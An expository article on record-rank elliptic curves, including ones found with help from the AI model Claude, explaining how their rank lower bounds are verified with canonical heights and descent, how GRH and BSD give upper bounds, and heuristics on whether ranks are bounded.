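Elkies and Klagsbrun found a rank 30 curve in September 2025 but did not publish it. They found it about a year after their rank 29 curve, and before Claude reached rank 30. Whether Alpöge, Howell and Claude were faster depends on when they started, which they do not seem to have disclosed.

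Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort, because searchers can divide the work among many computers. At the fastest sieve speed Elkies and Klagsbrun reported, 10,000 processor threads could give a first score to nearly five quadrillion numerator-denominator pairs in a day, far more than the tens of trillions of curves that Klagsbrun's code could handle in the search after 2019. There is no evidence that Anthropic used this much computing power, but a company that trains large AI models has access to far more than most number theorists do.

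The rank 31 curve is stronger evidence of Claude's contribution than the rank 30 curve. Nobody has reported finding a curve of rank 31 before #302. Elkies and Klagsbrun had found their rank 30 curve eleven months earlier, but Elkies's message of 29 August announced only size records for ranks 27 to 30 and no curve of rank 31. Two people working with Claude therefore seem to have found a rank 31 curve before the field's most successful record hunters did, though possibly by using those record hunters' methods.

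## Proving that the rank is at least 30 or 31

Anyone can check the ranks claimed for #273 and #302 without knowing how Alpöge, Howell and Claude found the curves. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard publishes the coefficients of each curve and the coordinates of its points, which are all the data the proof needs. A checker has to confirm that the discriminant is not zero, that every point satisfies the equation, and that the points are independent, which is the only step that requires any theory.

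### The discriminant and the points

Both curves have nonzero discriminants, so they are smooth. Without this check, anyone could claim rank 30, or any other rank, using the curve y² = x³ + x², which has discriminant zero and crosses itself at (0, 0). Its other rational points still form a group under the usual line construction, and each corresponds to a nonzero fraction u = (y + x)/(y − x). Adding two points multiplies their fractions. For example, (8, 24) has u = 2, (3, 6) has u = 3, and their sum (24/25, 168/125) has u = 6. A product of powers of different primes equals 1 only if every exponent is zero, so the points whose u values are the first 30 primes are independent.

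The points also need exact arithmetic, because a decimal approximation can't show that two sides of an equation are equal. Every point on #273 has the form x = r/d², y = s/d³ with whole numbers r, s and d. Write the curve as y² + xy = x³ + ax + b. Multiplying by d⁶ removes the fractions and leaves

s² + rsd = r³ + ard⁴ + bd⁶.

For the longest of the 30 points, d is 19963 and both sides are the same 119-digit whole number. A computer confirms this almost instantly, and a single wrong digit in x or y would almost certainly make the two sides unequal. In *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, Elkies likewise prints both coordinates of the first of his 17 points to guard against copying errors, even though x determines y up to sign.

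### Canonical heights and the regulator

Both tests for independence are easiest to follow on a small curve,

y² + y = x³ + x² − 2x,

with the points P = (0, 0) and Q = (−1, 1). On this curve the negative of (x, y) is (x, −y − 1).

The naive height h of a point is the natural logarithm of the numerator or denominator of its x-coordinate, whichever is larger in absolute value. Doubling a point multiplies h by roughly four, and the canonical height ĥ removes the "roughly" by taking a limit:

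ĥ(P) = lim h(2ⁿP)/4ⁿ as n grows.

The x-coordinates of 2P, 4P and 8P are 3, 114/121 and 1169154495/76860289. Dividing their naive heights by 4, 16 and 64 gives 0.275, 0.300 and 0.326, and the limit is 0.3270. Software computes the limit by adding one contribution from the size of the coordinates as real numbers and others from individual primes, because repeated doubling would soon produce enormous fractions.

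Only torsion points have canonical height zero. The heights also satisfy

ĥ(P + Q) + ĥ(P − Q) = 2ĥ(P) + 2ĥ(Q),

the same rule that squared lengths obey in a parallelogram. One can therefore define a counterpart of the dot product, the height pairing:

⟨P, Q⟩ = (ĥ(P + Q) − ĥ(P) − ĥ(Q))/2.

The pairing of a point with itself is the point's height, and the pairing is additive, so ⟨P + R, Q⟩ = ⟨P, Q⟩ + ⟨R, Q⟩. In the example, ĥ(P) is 0.3270, ĥ(Q) is 0.6867 and ⟨P, Q⟩ is −0.2685.

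For r points, the pairings fill a square table with r rows and r columns, and the determinant of this table is the regulator of the points. For P and Q it is

0.3270 × 0.6867 − (−0.2685)² ≈ 0.1525.

If the regulator is nonzero, the points are independent. To see why, suppose that n₁P₁ + … + n_rP_r = O with at least one nonzero coefficient. Pairing the left-hand side with any of the points gives zero, because O has pairing zero with every point. Combining the rows of the table with the same coefficients therefore gives a row of zeros, so the table's determinant, which is the regulator, is zero.

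The converse is also true. *ECPack.wl* (2026), which describes a Mathematica package, states both directions as one theorem. If the determinant is zero, any whole-number coefficients, not all zero, that make the rows sum to zero also make the points sum to a torsion point. A failed test can therefore yield an explicit relation, which the checker can confirm exactly by adding the points.

The regulator of the 30 points on #273 is about 1.07 × 10³⁷, and that of the 31 points on #302 is about 5.52 × 10³⁹. The rank bounds require only that both are nonzero. Replacing one point by its double multiplies the regulator by four without changing the number of independent points. Using half the height defined here, as some authors do, divides the regulator of 30 points by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

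Readers can repeat the calculation with PARI/GP, a free program for number theory. Its ellheightmatrix command computes the table of pairings from a curve and a list of points.

### Keeping rounding error under control

Canonical heights are real numbers, so a computer works with approximations, which could turn a determinant of exactly zero into a small nonzero number. For example, the three points P, Q and P + Q are dependent, so their true regulator is zero, but rounding every entry of the table to three decimals gives a determinant of about 0.00015.

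The remedy is to keep track of how large the error can be. Rounded to three decimals, the heights of P and Q are 0.327 and 0.687 and their pairing is −0.268, each off by at most 0.0005. The regulator is therefore at least

0.3265 × 0.6865 − 0.2685² ≈ 0.152,

so it can't be zero, and even these crude values prove that P and Q are independent. For P, Q and P + Q, the same reasoning gives a range of possible values that includes zero, and the calculation proves nothing.

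For 30 points, a program can do the same with interval arithmetic. It replaces each height with an interval that must contain its true value, then uses these intervals to calculate the determinant. If the resulting interval excludes zero, the points are independent. If it is too wide to exclude zero, the program starts again with more digits. The leaderboard gives the regulators of #273 and #302 to 60 decimal places, with values near 10³⁷ and 10³⁹. Only a very large rounding error could produce such values if the true value were zero, but a proof still needs a bound on the error, which the printed digits alone don't provide.

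### An exact test with squares modulo primes

A checker can prove that the points are independent without using real numbers. *On dependence of rational points on elliptic curves* (2016) lists heights, descent with 2-coverings and reduction modulo primes as ways to test whether points are dependent. The following test combines the last two. It uses reduction to prove that a given point is not twice another rational point, which is enough to establish independence. Reduction alone is not enough because a curve has only finitely many points modulo a prime, so any list of points on it becomes dependent there.

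Multiplying the equation of the small curve by 4 and adding 1 to both sides gives

(2y + 1)² = 4x³ + 4x² − 8x + 1.

A point of order 2 equals its own negative, so y = −y − 1, which makes the left-hand side zero and the x-coordinate a root of the cubic on the right. If that root were rational, its denominator would divide 4, so reducing it modulo 5 would give a zero of the cubic modulo 5. But the cubic takes the values 1, 1, 3, 1 and 4 modulo 5 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it has no rational root and the curve has no rational point of order 2.

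Modulo 11, the cubic has the root 2, since 32 + 16 − 16 + 1 = 33. The test is whether x − 2 is a square modulo 11, where the nonzero squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Modulo 23, the cubic has the root 13, and the test is whether x − 13 is one of the squares 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18.

| Point | x − 2 modulo 11 | x − 13 modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 0) | 9, a square | 10, a non-square |
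| Q = (−1, 1) | 8, a non-square | 9, a square |
| P + Q = (1, 0) | 10, a non-square | 11, a non-square |

The third row follows from the first two. Let e be the root of the cubic modulo the prime, and suppose that three points with x-coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie on the line 2y + 1 = λx + ν. The cubic minus (λx + ν)² is then 4(x − x₁)(x − x₂)(x − x₃). Setting x = e makes the cubic zero and gives

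(x₁ − e)(x₂ − e)(x₃ − e) = ((λe + ν)/2)².

The product of the three values is therefore a square. Modulo a prime, the product of two non-squares is a square, so among three points on a line either none or exactly two give non-squares. The sum of two points has the same x-coordinate as the third point on their line. It therefore gives a non-square exactly when one of the two points does and the other does not. (If a point reduces to O, it counts as a square. If its x-coordinate reduces to e, the derivative of the cubic at e takes the place of x − e.)

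Doubling a point therefore always gives a square. Each of P, Q and P + Q has a non-square in its row, so none of them is twice a rational point.

Now suppose that mP + nQ = O, with m and n not both zero. If both are even, doubling the point (m/2)P + (n/2)Q gives O, so that point must be O because the curve has no rational point of order 2. We can therefore halve both coefficients repeatedly until at least one is odd. If only m is odd, moving the even multiples to the other side shows that P is twice a rational point. Similarly, Q is twice a rational point if only n is odd, and P + Q is twice a rational point if both are odd. The table rules out all three cases, so P and Q are independent.

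The prime 11 would have been enough by itself, because the cubic has two more roots modulo 11, 3 and 5. The value x − 5 is a non-square for P and a square for Q, the same pattern as in the column for 23. A column for the root 3 would add nothing, because the product of the values for all three roots is always a square.

### From two points to thirty

For 30 points the table has 30 rows, with 0 for a square and 1 for a non-square. The row for a sum of points is the sum of their rows, with 1 + 1 = 0. If every sum of one or more different points from the list has a 1 in its row, none of these sums is twice a rational point, and the halving argument works as before. There are 2³⁰ − 1 such sums, just over a billion, but Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, can determine whether any set of rows adds up to zero without checking each sum.

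The matrix must have at least 30 columns. If its entries behave like coin tosses, about 32 columns are enough on average. A typical cubic has at least one root modulo two thirds of the primes, so small primes supply all the columns.

A few entries for #273 can be worked out by hand. Completing the square in its equation gives (2y + x)² = 4x³ + x² + 4ax + 4b, where a and b are the two long coefficients. Modulo 23, the right-hand side is 4x³ + x² − 5x + 2, which has no root, so #273 has no rational point of order 2. Modulo 11, it is 4x³ + x² + 2x + 9, which has the root 3. The shortest x-coordinate on the list, 20802191136944676997135829374, is divisible by 11, so x − 3 has remainder 8, which is not a square modulo 11. The point is therefore not twice a rational point. A full proof repeats this calculation for the other 29 points and for about 30 more columns.

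The exact test can fail on independent points. For example, P and 2Q are independent, but the row for 2Q contains only zeros, however many primes one uses. If a set of rows still adds up to zero as more primes are used, the checker can look for a rational point R whose double is the sum of the corresponding points, and replace one of those points with R. This divides the regulator by four. On a given curve, the regulator of independent points cannot become arbitrarily small, so the replacements must eventually end. The height test avoids these replacements but requires the error bounds.

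### What the two verifiers check

The leaderboard describes its entries as certified lower bounds for the rank, but the curve pages do not mention which independence test produces the certificate. Other people can download the data for each curve and run their own test instead.

Dujella's *Rank ≥ 31* lists the same 31 points for #302 as the leaderboard, in the same order. Comparing the two lists can catch a copying error, but Dujella's is not a separately found set of points.

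Epoch AI's verifier accepts only a list of exactly 30 x-coordinates, written as whole numbers or fractions, not decimal approximations. For each x, it solves a quadratic equation for y, and it rejects the submission if any y is irrational. It can use either solution for y, because the two points are negatives of each other.

Epoch's sample file shows why the independence test is necessary. The file contains the curve y² = x³ + 1 and the x-coordinates 2, 0 and −1, and Epoch warns that it only illustrates the format. The curve is smooth, and the points (2, 3), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are all rational. But they are torsion points, which give O when multiplied by 6, 3 and 2, respectively, and the curve has rank 0.

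Epoch AI does not state which independence test the verifier for this problem uses. According to its *About FrontierMath*, the company tests its verifiers on versions of the problems with known solutions and has both people and AI models review the code. For some problems, it accepts strong numerical evidence in place of a proof.

Verifiers of this kind are sometimes unreliable. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* records that the company removed two problems on 31 July 2026, one about surfaces and one about knots, because their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The risk is small for elliptic curves because the mathematics is standard and several public programs can do the same check. Epoch's announcement that its problem was solved refers to the leaderboard entries and does not mention running its own verifier.

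### The missing point on #273

The only known fault in the checking of these curves is that a point was lost from the original submission of #273 before the mathematical checks began. According to Sutherland's note on the leaderboard, the bug that may have caused this has since been fixed.

If one point were missing, the other 29 could prove only that the rank is at least 29, which would equal the 2024 record. Losing a point cannot produce a false record, because any part of an independent list is still independent. An error in the independence test would be more serious, because the test could then certify a higher rank than the points prove. Epoch requires a list of exactly 30 entries, so a list with a lost point would be rejected and the submitter would notice.

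### The limits of the check

The witnesses prove the lower bounds without relying on any unproved conjecture, as MathWorld notes. They don't show whether #273 has a thirty-first independent point or #302 has a thirty-second, because the check would come out the same either way.

The check also does not show that the listed points generate all the rational points. If they do not, even together with the torsion points, the regulators on the leaderboard are those of the full groups multiplied by the square of a whole number. For example, if the listed points and the torsion points generate only a third of the group, the factor is nine. Finding the missing generators would reduce the regulator but leave the rank unchanged. Showing that there are no further independent points requires an upper bound on the rank, which takes different methods, as Bober (2013) explains in *Conditionally bounding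 analytic ranks of elliptic curves*.

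## Bounding the rank from above

An upper bound on the rank has to come from some property of the curve other than its known points. For curves of this size, number theorists have used two such properties, the zeros of the curve's L-function and the class group of a number system built from the curve's equation. Both calculations assume some form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH), and the L-function calculation also assumes the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture (BSD). The rank of curve #273 is therefore proven to be at least 30, and it is exactly 30 if the conjectures used for the upper bound are true.

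### The L-function and its central point

The product that defines the L-function L(E, s) converges only when the real part of s is above 3/2, so one can't simply set s = 1. The modularity theorem, which Wiles, Taylor, Breuil, Conrad and Diamond proved in stages, extends the function to all complex s. It also gives a symmetry. If N is the conductor and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorials, then

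Λ(E, s) = N^(s/2) (2π)^(−s) Γ(s) L(E, s)

satisfies Λ(E, 2 − s) = εΛ(E, s), where ε is either 1 or −1. The sign ε is the root number of the curve.

The symmetry fixes the central point s = 1. If L(E, s) vanishes to order r at s = 1, then Λ(E, s) is close to a constant times (s − 1)^r near that point, and replacing s by 2 − s multiplies this by (−1)^r. The analytic rank r is therefore even when the root number is 1 and odd when it is −1.

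The root number depends only on how the curve reduces at the bad primes. Curve #273 crosses itself modulo each of its 14 bad primes. For such a curve, the root number is 1 exactly when the two tangent directions at the crossing are defined modulo p for an odd number of the bad primes p. Computing the root number this way requires factoring the discriminant completely.

Gross, Zagier and Kolyvagin proved that the rank equals the analytic rank, as BSD predicts, when the analytic rank is 0 or 1, but this result doesn't apply to the record curves. GRH for L(E, s) is the conjecture that every zero with real part between 1/2 and 3/2 has the form 1 + iγ with γ real.

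Calculating L(E, s) directly near s = 1 is infeasible for these curves, because the usual methods add up about √N terms. That is about 10⁷⁰ terms for the rank 28 curve of 2006 and about 5 × 10⁷³ for #273. Bober estimates that merely counting to 10⁷⁰ would take 10⁵³ processor-years. Even if the calculation were possible, a computed value very close to zero would not prove that the function vanishes.

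### Bober's sum over the zeros

Bober's method, which builds on earlier work by Mestre, bounds the analytic rank without locating a single zero. It uses the function

f(x) = (sin(πΔx)/(πΔx))²,

where Δ is a positive number that the user chooses. This function equals 1 at x = 0 and is never negative for real x. Now add up f(γ) over all the zeros 1 + iγ. If the analytic rank is r, then r of the zeros have γ = 0 and contribute 1 each, so

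Σ f(γ) = r + Σ f(γ) over the zeros with γ ≠ 0.

Under GRH every γ is real, so each zero's contribution is nonnegative and the total is at least r. A zero off the critical line would have a complex γ, for which f(γ) can have a negative real part. Such zeros could cancel some of the contribution from the central point, so the total would not be a reliable upper bound on r.

The total can be calculated because an identity called the explicit formula expresses sums over zeros in terms of primes. For this choice of f it reads

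Σ f(γ) = (ln N)/(2πΔ) − c − (1/(πΔ)) Σ (a_p ln p / p)(1 − ln p/(2πΔ)) + …

The sum on the right runs over the primes below e^(2πΔ), and c depends only on Δ. The dots stand for similar terms from the squares and higher powers of primes. As before, a_p is p + 1 − N_p, so primes where the curve has unusually many points raise the total. The prime sum is close to a Mestre–Nagao sum with different weights.

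The rank 3 curve y² + y = x³ − 7x + 6 has conductor 5077. With Δ = 2, the first term on the right is 0.679 and c is 0.364. The prime 29, for which N₂₉ = 36 and a₂₉ = −6, adds 0.081. All the primes below 286,751 and their powers add about 2.70, which brings the total to 3.015. Under GRH, the analytic rank is therefore at most 3. Bober checked the formula by finding 85,520 zeros of this L-function and adding up f(γ) over them. The two results differ by about six millionths.

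A larger Δ makes f narrower, so zeros away from the central point contribute less and the bound usually gets sharper. But the amount of computation grows exponentially with Δ. Raising Δ by 1 multiplies the range of primes by about 535, and raising it by 0.25 multiplies it by about 4.8. Bober found the method infeasible for Δ much above 4.

The total does not have to be very precise, because the root number can be used with it. If the number of known points has the parity that the root number indicates, the total only has to exceed that number by less than 2. Bober ran the method with Δ = 2 on every elliptic curve with conductor below 180,000, a set with 790,677 different L-functions. The total, rounded down, equalled the rank in all but 9,882 cases. In those it was one too high, an error that the root number corrects.

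For five former record curves, of ranks 20 to 24, values of Δ no larger than 2.5 were enough. For the rank 28 curve, even Δ = 3.2 gave a total of 31.30, which left 28 and 30 as possible analytic ranks. Andrew Booker and Jo Dwyer excluded 30 with a better choice of f. Klagsbrun, Sherman and Weigandt later excluded it with Bober's own f and Δ = 4, in about 40 hours on one desktop processor (*The Elkies Curve has Rank 28 Subject only to GRH*, 2016).

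### Exactly 30 for curve #273

Sutherland's note on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard applies Bober's method to #273 with Δ = 4.25. Assuming GRH for L(E, s), this gives an upper bound of 31 for the analytic rank. The root number is 1, so the analytic rank is even and therefore at most 30. If BSD also holds, the rank is at most 30, and since 30 independent points are known, it is exactly 30.

With Δ = 4.25, the sum includes every prime below about 396 billion. At the speed of the 40-hour calculation for the rank 28 curve, one processor would need roughly eight days to compute it. Sutherland posted his note less than five hours after the curve appeared, so he must have used faster code or many processors. He wrote smalljac, the program Bober's implementation uses to count points modulo primes.

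Neither GRH nor BSD alone would be enough to determine the rank. GRH would bound the order of the zero at s = 1, but without BSD no theorem would connect that order with the number of independent points. Without GRH, the analytic rank could be larger than this bound if there were zeros off the critical line.

The calculation also gives some evidence for BSD. Bober estimates that the total for a typical curve should be about (ln N)/(2πΔ), which is 12.7 for #273 with Δ = 4.25. The upper bound of 31 implies a total of about 31, so the zeros must be concentrated near the central point. A zero of order 30 at that point would explain this, with the other zeros adding only about 1. But the calculation can't distinguish 30 zeros at the central point from 30 zeros very close to it.

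### The claims for ranks 31 and 32

Much less is public about the upper bound for #302. In commentary on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, Howell describes the curve as "BSD + GRH certified to rank 31" but gives no value of Δ or other details. The commentary has the same timestamp as the submission, so the finders already had their upper bound when they published the curve. If they used Bober's method, they needed a total below 33, because the root number is −1 if the rank is 31 and BSD is true.

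For the rank 32 curve, #4239, Costa and Lozano-Robledo credit the upper bound to Hackfort, who has claimed that the rank is exactly 32 if BSD and GRH hold. They do not describe the calculation. Two days after the curve appeared, theHigherGeometer was already calling the rank exactly 32 under these assumptions. For Jain's smaller curve of rank at least 31 and Li's of rank at least 29, Costa and Lozano-Robledo list only lower bounds.

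Anyone with enough computing time could check these claims from the equations, as Sutherland did for #273. But an upper bound stated on its own, unlike a list of points, does not make the check any faster.

### The class group of a cubic field

Klagsbrun and his co-authors avoided BSD by using descent. Write the curve as Y² = F(x), where F is a cubic with leading coefficient 1 and no rational root, and let θ be one of its roots. The numbers a + bθ + cθ² with rational a, b and c form a cubic field, K. At a rational point,

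(x − θ)(x − θ′)(x − θ″) = Y²,

where θ′ and θ″ are the other two roots. The three factors have few primes in common, so each of them is nearly a square.

The exact test for independence in the previous section used x − e, where e was a root of the cubic modulo a prime. If we replace e with θ, then x − θ is a square in K exactly when the point is twice a rational point. Adding two points multiplies their values, up to squares. The rational points on a curve of rank r with no point of order 2 therefore give exactly 2^r different values up to squares, so an upper bound on the number of nearly square values in K, counted up to squares, also bounds the rank.

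That number depends partly on how numbers factor in the field. Factorisation need not be unique. Among the numbers a + b√−5 with whole a and b, for example, 6 is both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Number theorists restore uniqueness by factoring into ideals, which are certain sets of numbers that act as divisors. The class group records which ideals do not consist of the multiples of a single number. For some of these ideals, the square does consist of the multiples of a single number. Each independent class of such ideals allows one more independent value of x − θ, and the number of these independent classes is the 2-rank of the class group.

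Armand Brumer and Kenneth Kramer turned this into an inequality in 1977:

r ≤ g + u + n.

Here g is the 2-rank of the class group of K, and u is 1 if the curve's discriminant is negative and 2 if it is positive. The number n is a sum over the bad primes. A prime modulo which the curve has a node adds 1 if it divides the discriminant an even number of times. A prime modulo which the curve has a cusp adds one less than the number of prime ideals above it in K.

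The curve y² + y = x³ − 7x + 6 has prime discriminant 5077, so u = 2 and n = 0. Its rank is 3, so g must be at least 1, which means that factorisation in the associated cubic field is not unique.

For the rank 28 curve, u is 2. The primes 5, 7, 11 and 13 together add 4 to n and the prime 3 adds 2, so n = 6. The 28 points therefore prove that g is at least 20. If g is exactly 20, the inequality gives an upper bound of 20 + 2 + 6 = 28, so the rank is exactly 28.

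### What GRH contributes to the class group calculation

An upper bound on g comes from relations among a set of prime ideals that generates the class group. Each number in K whose prime factors all lie in this set gives one relation. Only the parity of the exponents matters for the 2-rank, so each relation can be recorded as a row of zeros and ones.

Klagsbrun and colleagues used 93,121 prime ideals of size below 1,202,639. They found 133,637 relations with a sieve like those used to factor large numbers, and added more from ordinary primes. The sieving took about two weeks of processor time, and the linear algebra took 15 minutes. After they made some repairs to the table, the relations showed that there could be at most 20 independent classes.

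The relations don't depend on any conjecture. GRH is needed to show that such small prime ideals generate the part of the class group that matters. Eric Bach proved that under GRH the prime ideals of size below 12(ln d)², where d is the discriminant of K, generate the whole class group, which gives the limit of 1,202,639. Minkowski's bound doesn't require GRH, but for this field it is about 10⁶⁸, far too large for any computer to check all the prime ideals below it.

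The calculation requires GRH for the Dedekind zeta functions of the unramified quadratic extensions of K, not for the L-function of the elliptic curve. The Dedekind zeta function of a number field is the sum of 1/(size)^s over all its ideals. An unramified quadratic extension of K is a larger field obtained by adding a square root to K without creating new repeated prime factors. With g = 20 there are 2²⁰ − 1 such extensions, or just over a million.

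The same paper treats the rank 27 curve, for which the inequality gives an upper bound of 22 + 1 + 5 = 28. The curve's root number is −1, so a theorem of Tim and Vladimir Dokchitser implies that the bound from a complete descent is odd. This lowers the upper bound to 27 without assuming BSD.

Elkies reported a bound of this kind for the rank 30 curve that he and Klagsbrun found in 2025. According to MathWorld, he wrote in a message of 29 August 2026 that the rank is exactly 30 under GRH for number fields, without assuming BSD. In the same message he announced record 2-ranks for class groups of cubic fields, 25 when the cubic has three real roots and 26 when it has one. Costa and Lozano-Robledo list BSD as an additional assumption for this curve, but MathWorld follows Elkies's own message and is probably right.

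### Exact ranks without any assumption

Before November 2026, the largest rank anyone had determined exactly without an unproved hypothesis was 20. Elkies and Klagsbrun set this record in 2020 with a curve that has a point of order 2. Dujella's *History of elliptic curves rank records* lists the earlier records of 10, 11, 14, 15, 17, 18 and 19.

A point of order 2 makes descent much easier. The cubic then has a rational root, and moving that root to zero gives an equation y² = x(x² + ax + b) with whole numbers a and b. At every rational point with x ≠ 0, x is the square of a rational number times a positive or negative divisor of b. Factoring b gives all these divisors, so this type of descent needs no class group. Li's 2026 curve of rank at least 22 also has a point of order 2, but there seems to be no published proof of its exact rank.

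For curves without a point of order 2, bounding the rank without assuming GRH used to be laborious. Elkies proved that a curve of the form y² = x³ + k has rank exactly 16 by unconditionally computing the class group of a quadratic field with a 30-digit discriminant. A standard unconditional calculation takes about as many steps as the square root of the discriminant, or 5 × 10¹⁴. Bounds on character sums reduced this to roughly the fourth root, about 2 × 10⁷. The field of the rank 28 curve has a 138-digit discriminant.

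### The proof of November 2026

Alpöge and Claude's proof of 20 November covers the Riemann hypothesis and GRH for Dirichlet L-functions, as Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A Dirichlet L-function is a series Σ χ(n)/n^s whose coefficients χ(n) are periodic and satisfy χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). One example is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. For each record curve E, the coefficients of L(E, s) are not periodic, and L(E, s) is not a product of Dirichlet L-functions. The proof therefore does not establish GRH for L(E, s), which Bober's method needs, and it does not address BSD.

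It doesn't cover the class group method either. The Dedekind zeta function of a number field is a product of Dirichlet L-functions only if the field has a certain kind of symmetry, which quadratic fields have and the cubic fields of these curves lack. GRH for all Dedekind zeta functions is often called the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. Cook (2026) notes in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge expected the method to reach that case with more time.

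Nine days later, Axiom Math proved part of the extension. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) proves GRH for the Dedekind zeta functions of all totally real fields, which are the fields generated by a number whose minimal polynomial has only real roots. The proof uses three published theorems, and Lean has checked the deduction from them.

This appears to make the record of 20 out of date. Elkies's 2006 curve has a positive discriminant, so all three roots of its cubic are real and K is totally real. The class group corresponds to unramified extensions in which real fields stay real, so the unramified quadratic extensions of K are totally real too. Axiom Math's theorem therefore proves every case of GRH that Klagsbrun and colleagues assumed, and the curve's rank is exactly 28 without any unproved hypothesis. No one seems to have stated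 this consequence in print yet.

The same reasoning should apply to the rank 30 curve of Elkies and Klagsbrun, whose discriminant is also positive. If Elkies used the class group of its cubic field in the same way, the curve's rank is exactly 30 unconditionally, and the record for exact rank has risen from 20 to 30.

| Curve | Exact rank | Assumptions in the original argument | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
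| Elkies, 2006 | 28 | GRH for Dedekind zeta functions | nothing |
| #398, Elkies and Klagsbrun | 30 | GRH for Dedekind zeta functions | probably nothing |
| #273 | 30 | GRH for L(E, s) and BSD | both |
| #302 | 31 | GRH and BSD | both |
| #4239 | 32 | GRH and BSD | both |

Curve #273 has a negative discriminant, so its cubic has only one real root and K is not totally real. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved that the zeta function of every number field has no zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000. This is weaker than GRH, which would replace that number with 1/2. Axiom Math cites a stronger result by Cureton and Thorner with 31/32, but that is still too weak to help here, because the limit on the size of the prime ideals would grow roughly like (ln d)³² instead of (ln d)². For a field as large as that of the rank 28 curve, the limit is about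 10⁸⁰, which is worse than Minkowski's bound.

Curves #302 and #4239 have positive discriminants, so Axiom Math's theorem applies to their cubic fields. Nobody seems to have published the class group calculation that is still needed for them. It would be harder than the one for rank 28, since the conductor of #302 has 163 digits, compared with 142 for the rank 28 curve. It might also fail to settle the rank, because descent can give a bound above the true rank when the Tate–Shafarevich group has elements of order 2. If the bound were 31 for #302 or 32 for #4239, the exact rank would follow without GRH for L(E, s) or BSD.

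## What record curves say about whether ranks are bounded

The curve of rank at least 32 shows that if the ranks of elliptic curves over the rational numbers have a maximum, that maximum is at least 32. It doesn't show whether a maximum exists, a question Henri Poincaré implicitly raised in 1901. More record curves can't settle this, because any finite list of curves has a largest rank. Proving that ranks are unbounded would take an infinite sequence of curves with ever higher ranks, and proving that they are bounded would take an upper limit that holds for every curve.

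### How expert opinion changed

Early researchers expected a bound. In 1950 Néron wrote that people considered one probable, although his own constructions gave infinitely many curves of what was then a high rank. Opinion changed in the mid-1960s. J. W. S. Cassels called a bound implausible in 1966, because theory shows that a curve can have high rank only if its coefficients are very large. On this view, the low ranks of curves with small coefficients are not evidence of a bound. John Tate and Mestre later also guessed that ranks are unbounded, and in 1992 Brumer wrote, "Today, it is believed that the rank is unbounded."

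Park, Poonen and colleagues (2016), in *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves*, suggest two reasons for the change. One is that the record kept rising. The other is that Tate and Shafarevich, and later Ulmer, constructed curves of arbitrarily high rank over a number system that number theorists often use as a model for the rational numbers. Its elements are fractions of polynomials in t, with the polynomials' coefficients taken modulo a prime. Poonen (2017), in *Heuristics for the arithmetic of elliptic curves*, answers that these curves are special because they can be defined over a smaller number system, which gives them extra structure. The rational numbers contain no smaller system of this kind.

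Farmer, Gonek and Hughes suggested in 2007 that the largest rank grows with the conductor N and is close to √(ln N · ln ln N). For the rank 3 curve of conductor 5077, this formula gives 4.28, and the rank is 0.70 times as large. For #398, the rank 30 curve of Elkies and Klagsbrun, it gives 41.8, and the ratio is 0.72. We would expect such similar ratios if ranks kept growing at this rate, but they cannot show that the growth continues.

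### A random matrix in place of a curve

The most detailed argument for a bound is the heuristic of Park, Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood. It replaces each curve with a random matrix that depends only on the curve's height. Here the height of y² = x³ + Ax + B, with A and B whole numbers made as small as possible, is

H = the larger of |4A³| and |27B²|.

Unlike the naive height on the leaderboard, H is not a logarithm. For #273 it is about 8 × 10¹⁹⁶.

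The matrices are alternating, meaning that the diagonal entries are zero and the entry in row i and column j is minus the entry in row j and column i. The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero, and the dimension of the kernel represents the rank of the curve. For example, the alternating matrix with rows (0, a, b), (−a, 0, c) and (−b, −c, 0) always sends (c, −b, a) to zero. Its kernel has dimension 3 if a, b and c are all zero and dimension 1 otherwise. If a, b and c are random whole numbers from −10 to 10, the kernel has dimension 3 with probability 1/21³, or 1 in 9,261.

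For an alternating matrix with n rows, the dimension of the kernel is even when n is even and odd when n is odd. In the model, n is equally likely to be even or odd. As H grows, the share of matrices with a kernel of dimension 0 therefore approaches one half, as does the share with a kernel of dimension 1. Number theorists expect the same split for the ranks of elliptic curves.

The matrices also model the Tate–Shafarevich group. The determinant of an alternating matrix of whole numbers is a square, and so is the size of this group if it is finite. A nonzero determinant represents the size of the group. Park and colleagues chose these matrices because they are the simplest known model of both the rank and the group, but they know of no alternating matrix that arises naturally from the curve.

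The size of the group also determines how large the matrix entries should be. For a curve of rank 0, the refined form of BSD says that L(E, 1) is the size of the group times Ω, an integral over the curve's real points, times some factors that matter little here. Multiplying A by λ⁴ and B by λ⁶ multiplies H by λ¹² and divides Ω by λ, so Ω is roughly H^(−1/12). L(E, 1) should be close to 1 on average, so the group's average size should be about H^(1/12). If the entries of an n × n matrix have size up to X, its determinant is typically about Xⁿ. The model therefore sets Xⁿ = H^(1/12).

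Park and colleagues prove that the kernel has dimension at least r with probability about

(Xⁿ)^(−(r−1)/2) = H^(−(r−1)/24).

In the three-row example, r = 3 gives X⁻³, which matches 1/21³ up to a constant factor. Curves become about H^(1/24) times rarer with each unit of rank beyond 1.

### Why the model allows only finitely many curves above rank 21

There are about H^(1/3) possible values of A and H^(1/2) possible values of B up to height H, so there are about H^(5/6), or H^(20/24), elliptic curves. Multiplying by the probability above gives the number with rank at least r:

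H^(20/24) · H^(−(r−1)/24) = H^((21−r)/24).

At r = 1 this is H^(20/24), the same power of H as for all curves, as expected if about half of them have rank 1. At r = 2 it is H^(19/24), which agrees with conjectures that other mathematicians had reached by different arguments. Earlier predictions for r = 3 disagree with one another, so they provide no clear test of the formula. At r = 20 the formula gives H^(1/24). This grows without limit, but H has to increase by a factor of about 17 million for the number of curves to double.

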